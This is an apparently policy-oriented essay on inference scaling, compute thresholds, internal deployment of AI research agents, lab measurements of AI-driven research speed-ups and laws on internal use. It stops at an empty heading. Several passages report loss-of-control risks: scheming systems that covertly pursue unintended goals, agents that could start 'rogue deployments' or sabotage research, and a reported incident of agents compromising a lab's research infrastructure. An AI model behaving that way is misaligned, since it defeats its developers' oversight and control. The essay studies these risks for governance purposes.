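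In one of their examples, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This system outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version that answered once. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Inference compute rose about 200-fold, and training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute.

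Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 and used ten times the inference. An agent that searched through possible programs gave a gain of more than 10 and used about 80 times the inference. Some techniques also needed fine-tuning, which typically took less than 1% of the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and warned against relying on any single estimate. Some of the large comparison models had been trained inefficiently, which made the techniques look more effective than they were. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these estimates implausible. For many agents they could not calculate a gain at all, because a model without a scaffold cannot do the task. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean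 that a model is as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute.

Later work supports the general finding that a developer can improve a model a lot without repeating its pre-training, but it gives less support to a fixed multiplier for each technique. For example, developers now train models to reason step by step, so adding that technique again brings little. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of ten parallel attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks where they tested it. On difficult mathematics, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

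### One model at several budgets

Recent studies measure how a model's score changes as its inference budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, though they used only 12 of the problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens, raising the budget to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a longer run added almost nothing.

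The largest differences come from cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's ability by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this task length from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

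AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a person would need to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. A test with a small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Token use varies a lot among tasks of the same length, and the data cover only cybersecurity and software.

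More inference does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget brought one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did help on Cybench, but on a benchmark of defensive security work the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some other models. The two Cybench results fit AISI's finding that newer models make better use of a large budget. They also mean that an inspector cannot apply one model's curve to another.

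### Ord's argument about copies and thresholds

Toby Ord has made the best-known argument about what this means for governance. He first set it out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which gives a rough rule for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so by this rule, using 100 times more inference on a task is worth about 25 times more pre-training. The example model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would perform like one trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

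This gain requires extra inference on every task. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies at once. The table applies this to the example model, again at 10% of peak speed.

| Tokens per task | FLOP per task | Chip-hours per task | Cost per task | Tasks per day on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | 0.56 | $1.10 | 43,000 |
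| 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 56 | $110 | 430 |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 560 | $1,100 | 43 |

Ord concludes that a model that is capable because of heavy inference would have a smaller immediate effect than one that is equally capable because of pre-training. The second model would probably be larger and cost more per token, so the difference between them is somewhat less than a hundredfold. Ord's main point, that a developer can have many ordinary copies or a few much better ones, still holds.

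Gains from extra inference cause problems for rules based on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A developer could afford this for a few important tasks even if it couldn't for all its customers. Adding inference to the threshold would not be a simple fix, because the rule would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself.

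In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break regulation based on training-compute thresholds. By October he was more cautious, and argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that inference scaling complicates these thresholds but regulators need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be among them. Many methods of using more inference also stop helping beyond a certain budget, and raising that limit takes research. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models post-trained to use a lot of inference, or thresholds based on tests of ability with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to consider inference when they assess risk.

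I find the later position more convincing. A training threshold is still a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but it does not set an upper limit on what those models can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly treats thresholds as a useful first screen that does not cover anything that happens after training.

The GovAI report also describes how inference can feed back into training. A developer uses heavy inference to get better answers from a model, trains a new version to give those answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The final network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead and 5,185 when it searched. When the report was written, nobody had shown that the method would work as well for language models. If it does, inspectors who see only inference may be seeing a developer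 produce training data for its next model.

### Declaring an inference budget

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model. Developers would also have to test the model for dangerous abilities at that budget and, for high-risk uses, keep records of its reasoning for auditors. Signed technical specifications and logs would support the declaration.

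This would at least prevent a developer from testing a model at a low setting and selling it at a high one. But the limit applies to each call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. A scaffold could stay within the declared budget on every call and still use a billion tokens. A limit on total tokens per task would be a better deterrent, though a developer could split one project into many tasks.

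The proposal is for companies that offer models through their own servers. It does not work well for open weights, which anyone can run with any budget. The proposal also relies on the developer's own records. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and judged that 15 already have some technology in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that is itself running the model.

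### What an inspector's test can establish

Suppose inspectors test the example model before they certify it, allow 2.5 million tokens per task, and find that it can reliably do cybersecurity tasks of up to two hours. AISI's results suggest that the same weights might manage 14-hour tasks with 50 million tokens per task. The inspectors' result would be correct for the budget and scaffold they used, but it would not be an upper bound for any other budget or scaffold.

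Inspectors could test at several budgets and report whether the score was still rising at the largest one. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested on command-line work were still improving at 10 million tokens. But inspectors cannot test a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, in which restrictions begin below the level of ability that people fear. Measurements since then suggest that the buffer would have to be large, and I know of no good way to calculate its size. An agreement could instead certify the weights together with a scaffold and a maximum budget, which would require inspectors to check what the developer runs.

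However, large inference budgets need many chips, which inspectors can count. At the speed in the table, a developer would need about 33,000 chips for the example model to complete 10,000 tasks of a billion tokens each within a week. A state that knew how many chips its rival had could estimate the maximum amount of such work its rival could do, even if it knew nothing about the scaffold.

The ceiling is much less useful for small numbers of tasks. A single billion-token task costs about $1,100 and would not stand out from a data center's ordinary work. A commercial data center with 100,000 chips already has the 33,000 needed for the larger project, and the developer could move them from customers to its own work without changing the chip count. Inference is also easier than pre-training to spread over many sites, so inspectors would have to count chips across the whole country.

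Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses secure hardware that could account for the computing a chip has done and help show that certain operations did not take place. In principle, this could cover inference as well as training, but the design is still at an early stage.

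## What changes when the developer runs the model as an automated AI researcher?

Of the developer's internal uses of the model, AI research should worry rivals most, because it can lead to a stronger model than the one the inspectors examined. To start, the developer only needs to give the certified model access to the company's code, permission to run jobs on the company's chips, and a scaffold that keeps many agents working at once.

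### The research loop

Much of AI research consists of trying changes to the way a company trains its models and keeping the few that help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, describes the stages. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and bad behaviour during training, and add the winning ideas to the training of a main model. For the developer of the example model, one round with agents could go as follows:

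1. An agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change, such as a new way of scoring rollouts.
2. It writes the code for the change, and a test to show whether the change helps.
3. It launches a small training run, watches for crashes and strange results, and restarts the run if necessary.
4. It compares the outcome with a run that lacks the change. A person or a lead agent then decides whether to try the change at a larger scale.
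5. Other agents write tasks, graders and worked examples for the next model's training data.
6. The developer trains a new model with the changes that worked, and the new model does the agents' work in the next round.

Only the last step needs a training run large enough to interest inspectors. The rest is inference and small experiments.

Agents have progressed further on some of these steps than on others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. At OpenAI, agents have so far done mostly engineering. In January 2026 they used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Several OpenAI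 teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

### The same weights for customers and research

A server keeps a copy of the model's weights in memory and uses it to answer many requests at once. One request may come from a customer who needs help with a spreadsheet and the next from an agent in the developer's research division. The server uses the same weights for both, and only the input and output text differs. Companies already share products between their staff and outside users in this way. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study of Codex, OpenAI's system for coding and other delegated work, whose users include OpenAI employees, outside organisations and private individuals.

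With the example model, 1,000 chips can generate about 43 billion tokens a day at the speed assumed in the previous section. If the developer gave a tenth of this capacity to research agents and kept serving customers with the rest, the hash and the chip count would stay the same. At 3 million tokens for an hour-long software task, which fits AISI's findings, the agents could attempt about 1,400 such tasks a day.

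The company can also use a model for research before customers have it. Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI's use of agents jumped when its staff got the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why internal deployment is hard to see

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. The paper defines internal deployment in terms of an AI "system" that only its developer can use. A "system" here is the weights together with things like prompts and databases that strongly affect what a model can do. A research system can therefore count as internally deployed even if its weights also serve customers. An agreement that applied the definition to weights alone would miss this case.

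Stix and colleagues point to three ways internal deployment may differ from a public service. The system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, a small group of people (or other AI systems) may have privileged access to it, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

One risk is loss of control. A company might unknowingly assign its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could gain access to computing power and other resources through its ordinary duties, and it would be helping to build its own successors. The danger would be greater if the company also used it to replace the safety researchers who were supposed to detect its scheming.

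The other risk is a hidden concentration of power. If automated research led to very rapid progress inside one company, its leaders could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. A rival state would presumably fear that concentration of power too, especially if the company's government shared in the advantage.

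Outsiders would see little because most of what they know about a model comes from its release, when customers try it, independent testers measure it and the company publishes documents about it. None of this has to happen for a model used only inside the company. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to have less and less reason to release their best systems. A company that automates its own researchers gets further ahead, which makes the system worth more to it as a researcher than as a product. Some systems might therefore never be released.

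The record since then is mixed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, so the company was not retreating from the market. But outsiders can't tell from frequent releases how far ahead the internal models are or what they are used for.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who may use the most advanced systems, and set up one body to decide on internal deployments and another to supervise them. They also recommend sharing information about internal systems with selected government agencies. This sharing would help a company's own government more than a rival government.

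### Why testing before release comes too late

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had made a related argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing products such as cars and children's toys just before sale works because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while still inside the company: thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and an agent with unintended goals can sabotage research or copy itself to other machines. Testing just before release is too late to prevent these harms if the company has already been using the model internally for months.

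A company can end the risks from internal use by stopping that use. But as long as it keeps the weights, someone may steal them, even if nobody is running the model.

METR recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor internal activity, and tell the public how they make these decisions. It still considers testing before release necessary because it can catch many harms caused by outside users.

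An inspection at the end of pre-training happens before a release test, so it partly meets this demand, but it cannot replace the monitoring that METR wants during internal use.

METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The damage occurred in the company's research systems, so a check on customer products would not have covered it.

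### How much of the research is automated?

The most detailed figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

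A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It looks separately at inputs (agent use and researchers' time), process (research activity and staff opinions) and outputs (including code, experiments and an index of model capability). Separating them is sensible because a developer could spend heavily on agents and get little extra research, or produce much more code without improving its models.

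OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Results also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

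These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so 46% does not mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also changed between March and October, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The rates are also a weaker guide to whole projects than to single tasks. If a project needed five tasks in a row, and success on each was independent of the others, agents that succeeded at each task 46% of the time would finish the project unaided only 2% of the time. At 79%, they would finish it 31% of the time. In practice, people step in after a failure and agents can try again. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

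OpenAI's staff nonetheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

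Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead reports the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its computing. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. The ratings come partly from Claude, so an outside check would be valuable.

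Google DeepMind came to a more modest conclusion in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, but that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. The article notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said people would keep oversight of it.

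Both statements can be true. AI can do a lot of useful work on a model without speeding up the lab's overall progress beyond its earlier trend, if the remaining work has become harder or people have become the bottleneck. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report also came out before three of the four Gemini 4 models. But Google's measurement is better evidence about the overall pace than a remark in an interview.

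### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR had the closest outside look at this question. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half of its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

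METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But this was not a controlled experiment, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, unlike much of research.

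The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and said a higher figure was plausible.

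This difference could matter a great deal for a deterrence agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and a friendly evaluator with inside access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, two hostile governments probably would too.

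### How large is the research workload?

OpenAI values its median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits the rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

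At $2,400 each, 1,000 researchers would use:

1,000 × $2,400 = $2.4 million a day

At list prices, the agents' work would be worth 2.4% of the revenue of a hypothetical large lab that earned $100 million a day from customers, or $36.5 billion a year. An inspector who watched only total activity could easily mistake the work for a normal change in demand.

The true total is probably higher, because a few people use far more than the median. In August the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Among 1,000 researchers, those 100 would use more than $700,000. The 400 between them and the median would each use at least $600, adding $240,000 or more. The average was therefore at least $940, over one and a half times the median. If the spread was similar in October, 1,000 researchers used at least $3.8 million a day. The lab in the comparison would still get more than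 96% of the combined value from customers.

The workload looks bigger when measured in chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the full $2.4 million a day would pay for 50,000 chips running around the clock. List prices also cover profit and other costs, so the actual number of chips must be well below that. But even 10,000 chips for the agents' inference would be a tenth of a 100,000-chip data center, and the experiments they launch need additional chips.

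Research's share of the lab's inference may not stay small. If agent use kept doubling every month, it would grow from $2.4 million to more than $100 million within six months. Growth at this rate can't last, because the lab would soon run short of chips or turn customers away. But even slower growth, if moderate, would make research a major use of the lab's inference.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

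So far, people still choose the goals and do much of the work. The bigger fear is that better models will speed up research, which will produce still better models, and so on without further help from people. A simple calculation shows what this would require. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the speed of research by g, while the next improvement takes d times as much research as the last. If the first generation takes time T, then after n more generations:

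time for the next generation = T × (d/g)^n

If T is six months, g is 1.5 and d is 1.2, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before: 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8. The first ten generations would take about 27 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace. If d is 1.8 instead, each generation takes 20% longer than the last, even though the agents keep getting better.

METR's result shows that one lab probably moved to a faster pace. A self-sustaining speed-up would require the pace to keep rising from one generation to the next, and nobody has published a measurement of that, so the result does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

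There are some reasons to expect AI research to accelerate. Agents' success rates at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months, and agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as code. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A new model can also take over all of the agents' work at once, whereas a company needs years to hire and train thousands of researchers.

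The main objection is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, a principle that engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at the old speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude has written more code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

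Estimates of productivity are easy to inflate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a fourfold gain. Its low-confidence guess is that in April 2026, AI helped about as much as having the staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. Research also needs computing power, so overall progress would be less than 1.55 times as fast.

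If AI eventually does all the work that people do now, Amdahl's limit disappears, but computing power would still be scarce. Ideas about training usually need to be tested in experiments, which require chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research and a typical experiment uses 1,000 of them for a day. The lab can run 100 experiments a day, whether its agents propose 200 or 20,000. Adding agents would lower that number if they took chips away from the experiments. If experiments and the final training run take half the time needed for each new model, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace.

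OpenAI's report calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The company's experience in August supports this. Security rules restricted work on the Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning and related work on models of its class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. An agreement that limits one model's use may therefore simply move the chips to other models.

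However, better researchers can get more from the same chips. They can choose more promising experiments, stop failed runs early and write faster code. They can also learn more from small trials, and Khatri and colleagues found that they could predict the second half of a reinforcement learning run from the first. Each gain in efficiency frees chips for more experiments. How far this can go depends on whether results from small experiments continue to hold for large models, which is still uncertain. Labs are also adding chips. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's available computing had also grown, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed.

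Computing power therefore looks more like a limit on how fast the loop can run than a guarantee that it won't start. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only compute limits the pace. Even with that limit, progress could be several times faster than it is today, enough to turn one state's small lead over another into a large one.

There probably won't be a clear moment when the model stops assisting researchers and starts working autonomously. The share of work that agents lead rises task by task, while the weights, chips and building may stay the same. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It adds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases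 by the companies.

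## What do laws and company commitments now require about internal use?

A few rules now require developers to report on internal use, but most of the reports go to regulators in confidence.

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

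These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to set up a confidential channel for the summaries. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public has no right to see them.

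Companies must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must state in each report whether the incident involved internal use.

These documents might not reveal an automated research program to a rival state, because the law defines catastrophic risk by physical and financial harm. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A company that used agents to double its pace of research could honestly report a low catastrophic risk, even if the faster pace alarmed other governments.

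The compute threshold leaves another gap. Pre-training the example model used only about an eighth of the threshold amount. Further training on the scale of Cursor's would bring the total to about 8 × 10^25, still below the threshold, and running the model as thousands of research agents doesn't count toward it. The developer might therefore have to send California reports about its larger models but not about this one.

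The law does not require an outside audit. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the state's attorney general enforces the law, which also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers spends on half a day of agent use. The whistleblower rules may therefore matter more than the fines, because an employee who works with the model can tell when a summary is misleading, which the state office that receives it usually can't.

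### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in late 2026 companies are preparing for it but don't yet have to comply.

The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. The New York law also creates an oversight office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that will publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A specialised office could become better at questioning companies than an emergency agency. But it will still depend mostly on what developers write, and a foreign government will see only what the office publishes.

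### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers smaller models. The example model is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the Act's systemic-risk rules apply if the developer sells it in Europe. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing and using the model.

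The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, as well as a report on each model before they release it. The report covers how the company uses the model, including to develop other models. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

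For a model on sale in Europe, a regulator can ask about internal use and check some of the answers. The law is less clear if the company keeps the model to itself. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a longer legal memorandum, calls it an open question whether the Act applies in that case, but argues that it usually does.

The EU AI Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service, and Apollo Research reads this to include a company that supplies a system for its own use in the EU. The Act could also apply if the company uses the system for business on the EU market, if staff in the EU use it, or if someone in the EU uses its output.

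The argument needs a further step for general-purpose models, because the Act applies to them when a company places them on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service. Apollo Research relies here on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent is such a system because it has tools and permissions.

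There are three main arguments on the other side:

- The same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that this describes its research agents. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which weakens the argument for any model above 10^25 FLOP.
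- The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A developer could describe months of internal use as development. Apollo Research replies that the exemption ends when internal deployment begins, but concedes that its exact scope, including whether it covers post-training, is still unsettled.
- The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research considers this exception narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. EU chemicals law draws a similar line and limits scientific research to controlled work at laboratory scale. The Commission could choose a broader definition that includes projects as large as a particle accelerator.

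I find Apollo's reading more convincing for a large model that a company uses in Europe to improve its products. The research exception doesn't fit a certified model that also serves customers, since research is not its only purpose. But all four routes require some connection to the EU. An American company that kept an unreleased model and its output in the United States, and let only its American staff use it, would have a good case that the Act doesn't apply. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses a rival would fear most.

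### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

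The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and sets out four layers of oversight. The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

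The first layer covers models "during training and deployment". Neither Mascellino nor the fuller account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes a separate rule for internal use. "Deployment" could reasonably include internal use, and the promise about hacking would mean little if it didn't cover agents inside the company. But the listed concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems, so a company could satisfy an auditor on all of them while its agents did most of its research.

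The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

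The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, so hiring one in December gives little indication of when anyone will have examined internal use, or how closely. Stan also notes that the director of national intelligence chairs the government task force that agreed on the dates. A foreign government is unlikely to see that office as a neutral source of reassurance.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

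The commitment that bears most directly on automated research so far comes from one company, Anthropic. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to stop a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

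Amodei reasons that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. It ranges from using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, which companies have long done, to a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period sets a boundary between these extremes without requiring anyone to decide how autonomous the research is.

A fixed wait might help because it would slow development proportionally more as progress speeds up. In the previous section's accelerating case, the first generation took six months and the tenth about three and a half weeks. If research stopped completely during a 14-day wait, the first generation would take about 8% longer and the tenth more than 50% longer. In practice, the older model can keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

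Amodei himself recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. BNN Bloomberg sees the difference as a sign that Anthropic is under pressure to keep up with competitors while satisfying investors.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

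The forecasts for the longer wait are based on applying it to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make frequent small improvements without ever triggering the wait. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as a new model. Anthropic currently decides this, and outsiders have no routine way to confirm that it waited, although records of its chip use could in principle help.

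Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. An inspector who monitored only large training runs would see the six-week delay but miss the 14-day wait, which probably matters more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation on risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block that use. Nobody has this power under California law, New York law or the White House accord. Lifland supports it but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

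### What METR could learn by asking

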